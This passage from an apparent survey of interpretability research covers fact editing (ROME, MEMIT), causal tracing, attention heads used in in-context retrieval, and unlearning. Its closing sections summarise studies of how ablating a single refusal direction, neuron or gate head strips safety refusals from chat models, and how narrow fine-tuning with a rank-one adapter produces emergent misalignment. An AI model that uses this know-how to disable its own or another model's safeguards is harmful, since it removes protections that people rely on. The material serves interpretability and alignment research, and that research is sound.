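The key k is the list of neuron activations on the subject's last token, averaged over about 50 short random texts placed before the subject. The value v is an output vector, optimised with the weights fixed so that the network gives the new answer, such as "Paris", while its continuations of "The Space Needle is a" stay about the same.

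The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that sends k to v and disturbs other memories as little as possible. Let K be a matrix whose columns are keys sampled from ordinary text, and write Ŵ = W + Δ. The edit changes the outputs for those keys by ΔK. Minimising the squared size of ΔK subject to Δk = v − Wk gives the condition ΔC = Λkᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is a vector still to be found. Solving for Δ gives Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, so the edited matrix is

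Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Substituting Δ back into Δk = v − Wk gives the formula for Λ. The change has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

Suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, k = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Then v − Wk = (−1, 1) and the denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). It sends (1, 0) to (0, 1), as intended, and still sends (0, 1) to (0, 1). But it changes the output for (1, 1), which overlaps with k, from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

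The matrix C determines which other keys the edit protects. If the sampled keys had been (1, 0) and (1, 1), C would have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the same formula would give a different edit.

| Key | Output before the edit | After, with C the identity | After, with C from (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |

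Both edits store the new fact perfectly. The second protects (1, 1), which was in the sample, and ruins (0, 1), which wasn't.

The text used to estimate C can greatly affect how much editing damages a model's other abilities. Researchers usually use Wikipedia, which contains little mathematics or computer code. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) made 20,000 edits to the model Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a later method that confines changes to directions the sampled keys don't use. The edited model solved 10.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when they estimated C from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they estimated it from text the model had generated. An experimenter who saw only the first result might conclude that facts and arithmetic share a component, when much of the damage came from the choice of sample.

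ROME worked well on facts. Meng and colleagues tested it on *CounterFact*, a collection of 21,919 false statements with rewordings and related facts that an edit should leave alone. On 7,500 of them, the edited GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose answer should not have changed, it ranked the right answer above the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but it ranked the right answer higher for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing the Space Needle's city doesn't change the answer to a question about Seattle's best-known landmark, so that answer needs a separate edit.

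*MEMIT*, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. Park and Jo (2026) explain in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* that MEMIT first computes the change each fact needs in the stream at the last layer of the chosen range. It then edits the layers from lowest to highest, each time dividing the remaining change equally among the layers not yet edited. With four layers and a required change of 8 units, the first layer's target is 2. If its edit achieves 3, the remaining 5 are divided among three layers, so the next layer's target is about 1.7. MEMIT recalculates after each edit because changing one layer alters the input to later ones.

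### Comparing traces with edits, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as support for their account of storage. They had also edited each layer of GPT-2 XL in turn and found that edits generalised best in the middle layers, peaking at the 18th, roughly where tracing effects were largest. But this compared averages, so middle layers could be the best place to edit most facts even if tracing gave no useful information about any particular one.

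Hase and colleagues tested this by comparing tracing results with editing success for individual facts. They chose 652 CounterFact statements that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they traced every layer, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. A rise from 0.02 to 0.99, for instance, would score 0.97/0.98, or about 99%.

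Editing a layer with a large tracing effect did not generally give a higher score, which it should have if facts were best edited where tracing locates them. The correlation between tracing effect and score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero in most other layers. Editing within layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, worked even for the many facts that tracing located outside it. Knowing which layer had been edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

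These two percentages make the result look stronger than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. The additional experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and with four other tasks, including making the right answer less likely and making it more likely. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was almost no use even for erasing a fact, where knowing the fact's location ought to help most.

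Tracing helped most in an artificial task where the researchers added noise to the subject, as in a corrupted run, and trained the network to give the right answer anyway. The effect was statistically clear but explained only about 3% of the variation. The experiments covered short English prompts and two older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

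Hase and colleagues offer an explanation based on the residual stream. Every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. Suppose layers 15 to 20 together add 5 units to the logit of "Seattle", and an edit at layer 6 leads to an extra 9 units for "Paris". The network now answers "Paris", but the weights that favour "Seattle" haven't changed. Hase and colleagues summarise the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

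They also point out a difficulty with it. Swapping layers of a transformer usually damages the network badly, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They leave this difficulty unresolved.

Benz and colleagues give an example of an edited fact that emerges at an earlier layer than the original. They looked at which words GPT-2 XL would predict if it stopped at each layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a word linked to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. They argue that a real change to the model's stored knowledge of Musk's birthplace should have emerged at a similar depth to the original. This is a single case, chosen to demonstrate their software, but it is what we would expect if the edit had overridden the original fact instead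 of replacing it.

If edits do work this way, a successful edit shows that a location can control the answer, but not that training stored the answer there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. Researchers often check a proposed location by changing activations there and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Wang and Veitch adapted a training method used to align language models so that it finds the best possible edit at any given set of locations. In their test case, optimised edits at random locations could work as well as aligning the whole model. They concluded that a successful local edit is little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. A fair test would compare the proposed location with random ones, with equal effort spent optimising the edit at each.

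Tracing can still be accurate despite these results. It shows the route information takes when the network recalls a fact from a particular prompt, while an edit tests where a new signal could override the answer. Weight patching comes closer to showing where training made its changes, with the limits described in the previous section.

### Evidence from newer models

Since 2025, several groups have repeated these comparisons in other kinds of model. Park and Jo studied *masked diffusion models*, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. They paired each one with a conventional left-to-right model of similar size. In both kinds, the largest MLP effects were usually in early-to-middle layers at the last token of the subject, but they were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

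Park and Jo then compared tracing with editing across layers. In LLaDA, a diffusion model trained from scratch, edits worked better in layers with stronger tracing effects, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, which began as a conventional model, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain the low correlation, since tracing in Dream agreed almost perfectly (0.98) with each of two other ways of locating facts. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because Park and Jo averaged over facts before comparing layers. Their result supports choosing a good layer for the model as a whole, not a different layer for each fact.

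They also showed that editing the right location isn't enough. When the new answer was one token long, edits succeeded 92% of the time in LLaDA and 98% in the matching conventional model, LLaMA-3. With four tokens, success fell to 27% in LLaDA but only to 89% in LLaMA-3. The researchers had computed the value v with every token of the answer blank, but LLaDA fills in the blanks one at a time, so the edit also had to work on partly completed answers, for which it had not been optimised. Including such answers in the optimisation raised LLaDA's success to 73% while editing the same layers.

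The traced location can also depend on the wording of the prompt. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts. "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" pointed to layer 12, "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" to layer 16, and a sentence about the most iconic structure in the city to layer 20. Two prompts about the Space Needle pointed to layers 14 and 18. These are isolated examples, and with wide restoration windows a shift of four layers may mean little, though a shift of eight is harder to dismiss. The network may use partly different routes for different sentences, in which case "the layer where the fact is stored" isn't well defined.

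The balance between MLP and attention varies between models too. In *Balancing Knowledge Updates*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5-7B and found the usual MLP effect in the middle layers and a strong attention effect in roughly layers 1 to 5. Park and Jo found a smaller early attention effect in the same model and in Dream, which was built from it. Liu and colleagues conclude that attention weights also store facts, and they edit the MLP and attention weights in proportion to their tracing effects. But the trace can't show whether early attention matters because it stores facts or because it combines the words of a name, such as "Eiffel" and "Tower", before any layer recalls something about it.

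*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to tracing. It reports that, in a model that answers spoken questions, layers with larger tracing effects gave better edits. The scores for the three highest-ranked layers fit this pattern less well. When the edit was made in the part of the model that processes language, using the subject's last word, the top-ranked layer scored 56.5 out of 100 and the third-ranked 63.9. When it was made in the audio part, using the subject's first word, the top-ranked layer again scored lowest, though by less than two points. Tracing may have identified a good region of the network to edit, but it didn't predict which layers within that region would give the best edits.

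### Does each kind of learning have its own layers?

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) tested how the choice of layers to train affects what a model learns. They confined low-rank adapters to an early, middle or late quarter of the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and compared these with adapters in every layer. The model had to learn five kinds of material: new words for familiar concepts, facts, rules about when to respond in a certain way, causal rules and step-by-step procedures. For each, they measured *acquisition* (whether the model learned the material and recognised it in other wordings), *transfer* (whether it applied the material to new cases) and *boundedness* (whether it avoided using the material where it didn't apply).

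| Material | Best result with adapters in one region | Adapters in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| New words | Early: 97.2% acquisition, 68.0% boundedness | 99.7% acquisition, 39.7% boundedness |
| Facts | Late: 52.1% acquisition, 63.1% transfer | 89.6% acquisition, 82.0% transfer |
| Response rules | Late: 93.1% acquisition; middle: 85.8% boundedness | 94.0% acquisition, 89.6% boundedness |
| Causal rules | Middle: 98.5% acquisition, 68.0% transfer | 100% acquisition, 80.2% transfer |
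| Procedures | Middle: 75.6% acquisition, 62.4% transfer | 82.7% acquisition, 68.7% transfer |

The results for response rules are the most relevant to trained behaviour. Late layers were better for learning what to do, while middle layers were better in all five models tested for learning when not to do it. A behaviour may therefore have at least two parts that an experimenter could damage separately. In the running example, the model might still be able to write the dose warning but start adding it to recipes.

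For facts, early adapters did much worse than late ones, with 20.4% transfer against 63.1%. ROME and MEMIT usually work best in early-to-middle layers, so the best place to add a fact seems to depend on the method as well as the fact. Ramnauth and Scassellati measured only where learning works when it is confined to part of the network, not where it would settle without that restriction, and they warn against reading their results as evidence of separate modules.

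### Do edits survive further training?

Most studies of editing measure success immediately after the change, which corresponds to the first column of the two-by-two test in the opening section. Ramnauth and Scassellati cite earlier work in which repeated or large-scale editing degraded previously edited facts. Ordinary fine-tuning after an edit is a closer test of persistence.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), researchers edited language models, fine-tuned them and checked the edits again. The edits decayed, and AlphaEdit's decayed more than MEMIT's. Fine-tuning only the edited layers effectively removed the edits. Surprisingly, fine-tuning only the other layers damaged more edits than fine-tuning the whole model.

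The ROME formula suggests how training could weaken an edit without changing the edited weights. Earlier layers compute the key, so training them can change the subject's key from k to k′. The edit then adds Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ to the layer's output instead of Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀk. If C is the identity, k = (1, 0) and k′ = (0.6, 0.8), the edit has 60% of its original strength. If the original fact is still stored elsewhere, as the override hypothesis implies, the model could start producing it again. A later section on unlearning discusses whether removed knowledge returns in this way. In this case, whether the new fact lasted would depend on the earlier layers, even though it was stored in the edited matrix.

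Hase and colleagues found that ROME works almost equally well at most layers of GPT-J, so an experimenter could use it to test whether a fact's location affects how long it lasts. She could write the same false fact into different layers of separate copies of the model and keep the copies that perform equally well right after the edit. These copies would differ mainly in where they hold the fact. If she then gave them identical further training, any consistent difference in how well the edit survived would show that location affects persistence. She could also check whether the original trace had predicted which copies would keep the edit.

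## Can stored knowledge and information from the prompt be disabled separately?

A language model can answer a question about the Space Needle from its weights or from a sentence in the prompt. Only the information in the weights remains after the run ends. Researchers call these *in-weights* and *in-context* learning. They are the closest thing a language model has to the long-term and short-term memory of the patients in the opening section, so we can ask whether damage to the model can also disable one and spare the other.

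Information in the prompt is short-lived, but the ability to use it comes from training and depends on the weights, as does the ability to recall stored knowledge. Disabling one of these lasting abilities and sparing the other can show that they depend on different components, but not what makes a stored behaviour last.

### Three kinds of head that use the prompt

The main candidates are attention heads, since only they move information between tokens. An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already appeared in the prompt. If a text mentions "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head attends to the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely. To find such heads, researchers show the network a random sequence of N tokens twice and compute an *induction score* for each head:

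I = (1/(N − 1)) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the attention that token i gives to token j. In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. The second A, at position 6, should attend to the B at position 2. If the four relevant weights are 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.8.

A *retrieval head* copies an answer out of a long text. To find these heads, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text and asked the network about it. A head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it attends to most strongly just as the network writes the same token, averaged over about 600 tests. Only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1.

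A *function-vector head* carries a summary of the task that examples in the prompt demonstrate. For example, a prompt might demonstrate antonyms by giving "hot: cold" and "tall: short" before "big:". To score a head, researchers average its output over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If this raises the probability of "small" from 0.05 to 0.15, the head scores 0.10. This score measures the effect of an intervention, whereas the other two scores are based on where a head attends.

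### Recalling a list in order

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether induction heads matter for repeating a list. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters. A copy followed each of the first nine, and the network had to write the copy of the tenth. The researchers measured how likely the network was to follow each recalled letter with the correct next one.

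In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ablating the 50 heads with the highest induction scores cut this probability from 0.98 to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads cut it to 0.90. Ablating a single head had little effect. The table gives the results for all four models that learned the task. Before ablation, the probability was at least 0.97 in each of them.

| Model | 50 induction heads ablated | 50 random heads ablated | 100 induction heads ablated | 100 random heads ablated |
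|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Llama, base | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, instruction-tuned | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Qwen, base | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

The choice of heads clearly matters when 50 are ablated, but ablating 100 random heads ruins recall in most of these models. Results also varied greatly between prompts. For base Llama with 50 induction heads ablated, the standard deviation was 0.46, so the average of 0.64 probably combines many near-perfect copies with many failures. The induction heads also don't form a sharply separate group. In the instruction-tuned Llama, induction scores averaged 0.31 with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the 50 highest-ranked heads may differ only slightly from those just below them.

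A second experiment suggests that the heads involved are spread through the network. Bajaj and colleagues showed each model 500 common words in random order, then repeated one of them and measured the probability the model gave to the word that had originally followed it. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, this probability fell from 0.043 with one induction head ablated to 0.014 with 100 ablated. With 100 random heads ablated, it was 0.069. Across the models, ablating induction heads in only the upper or lower half of the layers had a weaker effect than ablating the same number throughout. Neither experiment tested stored facts, so we can't tell whether the ablations impaired only the models' use of the prompt.

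### Copying a pattern and learning a task

Repeating a list is only one way to use a prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to seven billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five.

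The scores are nevertheless correlated. In most models, heads in either group ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score. Ablating induction heads could therefore harm performance only because some of them also act as function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the highest-scoring heads of one kind while leaving the top 2% of the other kind intact. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, giving the model ten examples each time.

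Ablating function-vector heads still caused a large loss of accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones. But induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for another measure, how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This was true in models above about 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

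This double dissociation means that "in-context learning" includes at least two ways of using the prompt that can be disabled separately, so anyone who claims to have disabled it should name the task.

A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in pretraining, and that these scores later declined. Retrieval heads seem more stable once pretraining is over. Wu and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between the retrieval scores of base models and those of versions trained further on long texts or tuned for chat. An experimenter could therefore expect a list of retrieval heads to remain useful after moderate further training.

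### Damaging retrieval and sparing stored facts

Wu and colleagues found that disabling 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while disabling random heads did much less harm. Disabling fewer retrieval heads often left part of the answer intact, so retrieval is evidently spread across them. With a needle about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park, for example, a model might recall the sandwich but omit the park.

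Wu and colleagues also gave one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, three tests of knowledge and reasoning. Disabling retrieval heads made little difference when the model answered immediately, but considerably worsened its performance when it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that immediate answers rely mainly on stored knowledge, whereas written reasoning requires the model to keep retrieving information from the question and its own earlier steps. This is only rough evidence that disabling retrieval heads leaves stored knowledge intact, because the tests also measure other skills.

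In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) tested stored facts more directly. They looked for heads that retrieve information without copying words. Suppose a long text mentions that Yuki lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question asks who lives in France. A useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" but raise the logit of "Yuki". The retrieval score described above would not count this as retrieval, because the head attends to a different token from the one the network outputs.

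Their method measures how much a head adds to the right answer's logit from each position in the text:

φⱼ = αⱼ × (u · W_O vⱼ)

Here αⱼ is the head's attention to position j, W_O vⱼ is what the head would write from that position at full attention, and u is the vector that converts the stream into the answer's logit. The head's score is the needle's total contribution minus the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text. In an illustration from the paper, a 12-token needle adds 4.7 to the logit, while the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3. The other text therefore adds an average of 58.3 × 12/2,988 ≈ 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head scores 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5.

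Gema and colleagues ablated the top-scoring heads in six models by making their attention ignore the content of the current token. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the right ones from 0.401 to 0.000. The overlap was 0.292 when they chose the 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' score, and at least 0.358 when they chose heads at random. To test whether removing any heads that favour the right answer would have the same effect, they also ablated heads that favoured it mainly because of text outside the needle. Retrieval remained close to normal.

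The same models had to name the country each city is in, answer 100 questions about popular subjects, and add or subtract two numbers. Ablating the retrieval heads left average accuracy on these tasks close to normal.

### Measuring the dissociation

To compare the two effects, Gema and colleagues defined a *dissociation score*, the relative drop in retrieval minus the relative drop in accuracy on tasks that don't require retrieval:

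DS = (R₀ − R)/R₀ − (P₀ − P)/P₀

R₀ and P₀ are the values before ablation, and R and P are the values after it. Suppose ablation lowers retrieval from 0.80 to 0.20 and accuracy on stored facts from 0.90 to 0.855. The relative drops are 0.60/0.80 = 0.75 and 0.045/0.90 = 0.05, so the score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. A score of 1 would mean that ablation destroyed retrieval without harming the other tasks. In all six models, ablating the heads selected by the new method gave a higher score than ablating heads selected by the older methods or at random.

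P can understate damage to stored facts because it averages the two sets of factual questions with the arithmetic. If accuracy on all three starts at 0.90, and both sets of facts fall to 0.81 while arithmetic is unaffected, factual accuracy has dropped 10% but P has dropped only 6.7%. The comparison also has the problem of unequal difficulty described in the opening section, because the factual questions were about well-known subjects, while Qwen3-8B scored only 0.401 on the retrieval task before any ablation. The random-head control makes general damage an unlikely explanation, but questions about obscure facts would be a stricter test.

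The result also doesn't show that separate heads handle stored facts and information from the prompt. Causal tracing, described in the previous section, suggested that attention carries stored facts to the end of the prompt, and some retrieval heads might help carry them. If so, self-repair could hide the effect of removing those heads. To measure the overlap, researchers would need to score each head's contribution to answers from memory separately, then compare the highest-scoring heads with the retrieval heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did for induction and function-vector heads.

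The ablations also show only the combined effect of the selected heads. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B matched those chosen by their own score. They therefore recommend treating the selected heads as a collective circuit. Ablating this circuit also harmed literal copying in five of the six models, so its function isn't limited to non-literal retrieval.

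### Removing a fact but not the ability to use it

A double dissociation also requires the reverse result, where a network loses a stored fact but can still use that fact when the prompt states it. ROME alone can't show this, because it replaces the fact with a false one. *Unlearning* methods, which train a finished network to lose specified knowledge, suit this test better.

In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) used six unlearning methods to remove some of the facts that models had learned about invented authors. They asked each question both on its own and with a passage containing the answer. All six methods made the models worse at using the passage. One method, RMU, trains the network to move its activations on the unwanted material towards a random vector. This also disrupts processing of that material when it appears in the prompt, and the model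 often produced meaningless strings of syllables.

To prevent this, Peng and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises the altered model for answering differently from the original model when the passage is present. The table gives the share of answers an AI judge marked correct for RMU and for NPO, a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted answers.

| Model and method | Standard: from memory | Standard: with passage | Added term: from memory | Added term: with passage |
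|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-2B-IT, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

With the added term, RMU produced almost exactly the pattern required for a double dissociation, and performance on other material fell only slightly. However, the added training used the same facts and the same kind of passage as the main test. The models did worse with longer passages or conflicting information, though still much better than after standard unlearning. Peng and colleagues also retrained the network instead of disabling a part they had located. The network may have learned to withhold the facts unless a passage was present, a possibility discussed in a later section on suppression.

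Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) came closer to an ablation in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split MLP weight matrices into components and ranked them by curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when the weights move in a given direction. Each memorised text has high curvature, but the directions differ between texts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for 999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The first averages 0.1 and the second averages 1, so the first ranks lower.

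Removing the low-curvature components consistently harmed recall of stored facts, but the models could still answer factual questions when the prompt supplied the information. Logical reasoning also survived, but arithmetic suffered, so the removed components support more than facts. The method removes a broad class of knowledge rather than one chosen fact. By contrast, the retrieval-head ablation spared both stored facts and arithmetic.

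Stored knowledge and the use of information from the prompt can therefore each be damaged while the other is largely spared, but the evidence for the two directions comes from separate studies. The most comparable results are from Qwen3-8B, where ablating 50 heads destroyed non-literal retrieval and largely spared stored facts, while RMU with the added term removed stored facts and spared use of the passage. The tests still differed, because the retrieval task required the model to infer the answer from a sentence hidden in thousands of tokens, whereas the passages in the unlearning study stated it almost word for word.

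A stricter experiment would apply both interventions to copies of one model and test them on the same facts. When a question comes with a passage, the passage could give a false answer, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. A reply of "Seattle" would then come from the weights and a reply of "Paris" from the prompt, so a model that had lost the ability to use the passage could no longer pass by relying on memory.

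## Can one direction, neuron or adapter control a trained disposition?

Fine-tuning can give a model a *disposition*, a tendency that appears in answers to many unrelated prompts, such as refusing harmful requests or recommending needless risks. Although these tendencies are broad, researchers have in several cases switched one off, and sometimes on, by changing the activations along a single direction.

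### The refusal direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at several positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and each difference gave one candidate direction. They then used 32 more instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that best controlled refusal while changing other behaviour least.

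To test whether the direction was necessary for refusal, the researchers removed it from the residual stream while the models answered 100 harmful instructions that had not been used to find it. The intact models refused nearly all of them. Without the direction, the models refused less often and produced unsafe answers. To test whether the direction was sufficient for refusal, the researchers added it at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless instructions, and the models refused these too. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

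General ability changed little. For the largest model in each of the five families, scores changed by −1.4 to +0.1 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by −0.7 to +1.5 points on school mathematics. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five. Its questions cover conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may come from changing the same disposition.

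The prompt can affect how much refusal depends on the direction. The altered Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its developer's default instructions in the prompt, and to 22.6% with them. Those instructions included safety guidelines, which may have given the model another way to refuse, although Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the instructions didn't fully explain the difference. Default instructions made little difference in the Qwen models.

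It is also unclear whether the direction represents refusal itself or something earlier, such as "this request is dangerous", because removing either would stop the refusals. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Arditi and colleagues present their result as proof that such a direction exists in those models, with no guarantee that it exists in larger or later ones.

### One direction or several?

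Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of prompt, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on the refusal rate, for both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more information.

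The difference was larger when directions were removed. Without the safety direction, models largely stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined roughly 30 to 50% of requests in several other categories. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal more broadly.

Joad and colleagues explain this by proposing that all kinds of refusal share a core, and that each kind also has parts of its own. As an invented example, suppose an activation consists of three numbers, the first of which measures the shared core. Safety refusals use the direction (1, 1, 0) and refusals of incomplete questions use (1, 0, 1), so the cosine between them is 0.5. Adding either direction raises the core by the same amount, so both increase refusal. But removing the safety direction from the activation (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which still contains half of the core,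 so the model might still decline an incomplete question.

Researchers have also traced refusal to individual components. *How Alignment Routes* describes a "gate" attention head in the middle layers that responds to the request's content and triggers later heads, which amplify the signal towards refusal. The same arrangement appeared in 12 models from six developers. The gate contributed less than 1% of the direct effect on the output, but interventions showed that it was necessary. A search that ranked heads by direct effect would probably have missed it. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that changing one MLP neuron can stop refusal in models of up to 70 billion parameters.

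In smaller models the refusal gate was a single attention head, but in larger ones it was a band of heads across neighbouring layers. Ablating one head had an effect up to 58 times weaker in a model of 72 billion parameters, so an experimenter who tested heads one at a time there could wrongly conclude that attention had little to do with refusal.

### Concentration as a product of training

The way developers teach a model to refuse may affect whether refusal depends on a few components or many. To test this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model imitates example answers. In a version with reasoning, each example also explains why the request is safe or harmful before giving the answer. In ORPO, a form of *preference optimisation*, the model learns from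 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

They then used activation patching to measure how much the leading heads and MLPs affected refusal. In the table, components with positive scores promote refusal and those with negative scores suppress it.

| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | With reasoning | Preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One head dominates (−0.33) | One MLP dominates (+0.90) | Effects spread over MLPs |
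| Gemma-2-9B | Effects spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) | Uneven, with two notable MLPs (−0.44 and +0.25) | Effects spread evenly (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | Late MLPs promote refusal | One MLP works against refusal (−0.36) | Late MLPs promote refusal (one at +0.48) |

The training method matters. In Gemma, adding reasoning to the examples made an even spread uneven. But the same method also gave different results in different models. This is evidence against the claim in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that the post-training recipe, and not the architecture, determines how concentrated refusal is. The comparison with preference optimisation is less reliable than the others because that method used 11,179 prompts, while the other two used 20,000.

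Where the effects were spread evenly, which component ranked as most important depended on the sample of prompts. Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts many times and checked whether the components stayed in the same order. In Gemma, the rank correlation was 0.93 for the version trained with reasoning but only 0.45 and 0.39 for the other two. Components with nearly equal effects change places when the sample changes, so a search that reports only the top component can name a different one each time.

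A concentrated effect was also hard to control. In the Llama model trained on plain examples, the head with the strongest effect reduced refusal, and adjusting it made the model repeat single words or the user's question. Adjusting one head in the corresponding Gemma model did little, which the researchers attribute to self-repair.

Developers could also try to make a behaviour depend less on a single component. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues randomly remove the refusal direction during safety training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it.

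It is tempting to assume that refusal spread over many components would also survive further training better. That might be true if later training damaged only a few components. But ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight at once, in which case having many contributors may offer little protection. Nguyen and colleagues compared finished models, so their main results don't settle the matter. An experimenter could give versions with equal initial refusal rates the same further training and compare how much refusal each one lost. (Later fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when its examples are harmless, as a later section discusses.)

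### Emergent misalignment and the rank-one adapter

In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned on reckless financial advice may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a set of such models on bad medical advice, extreme sports and risky financial advice.

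Some of these models use a low-rank adapter of rank one, the smallest possible, which consists of one column vector b and one row vector aᵀ. For an input x, the adapter adds b(a·x) to the layer's output, so the input changes only how much of b is added. For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the opening section, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, 1/2,048 as many as the matrix. An adapter on an MLP's down matrix adds its multiple of b directly to the residual stream.

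A change this small can therefore install a broad disposition. But the experimenters chose where to put the adapter and froze everything else, so training could change only the adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning might not confine the disposition to the same place.

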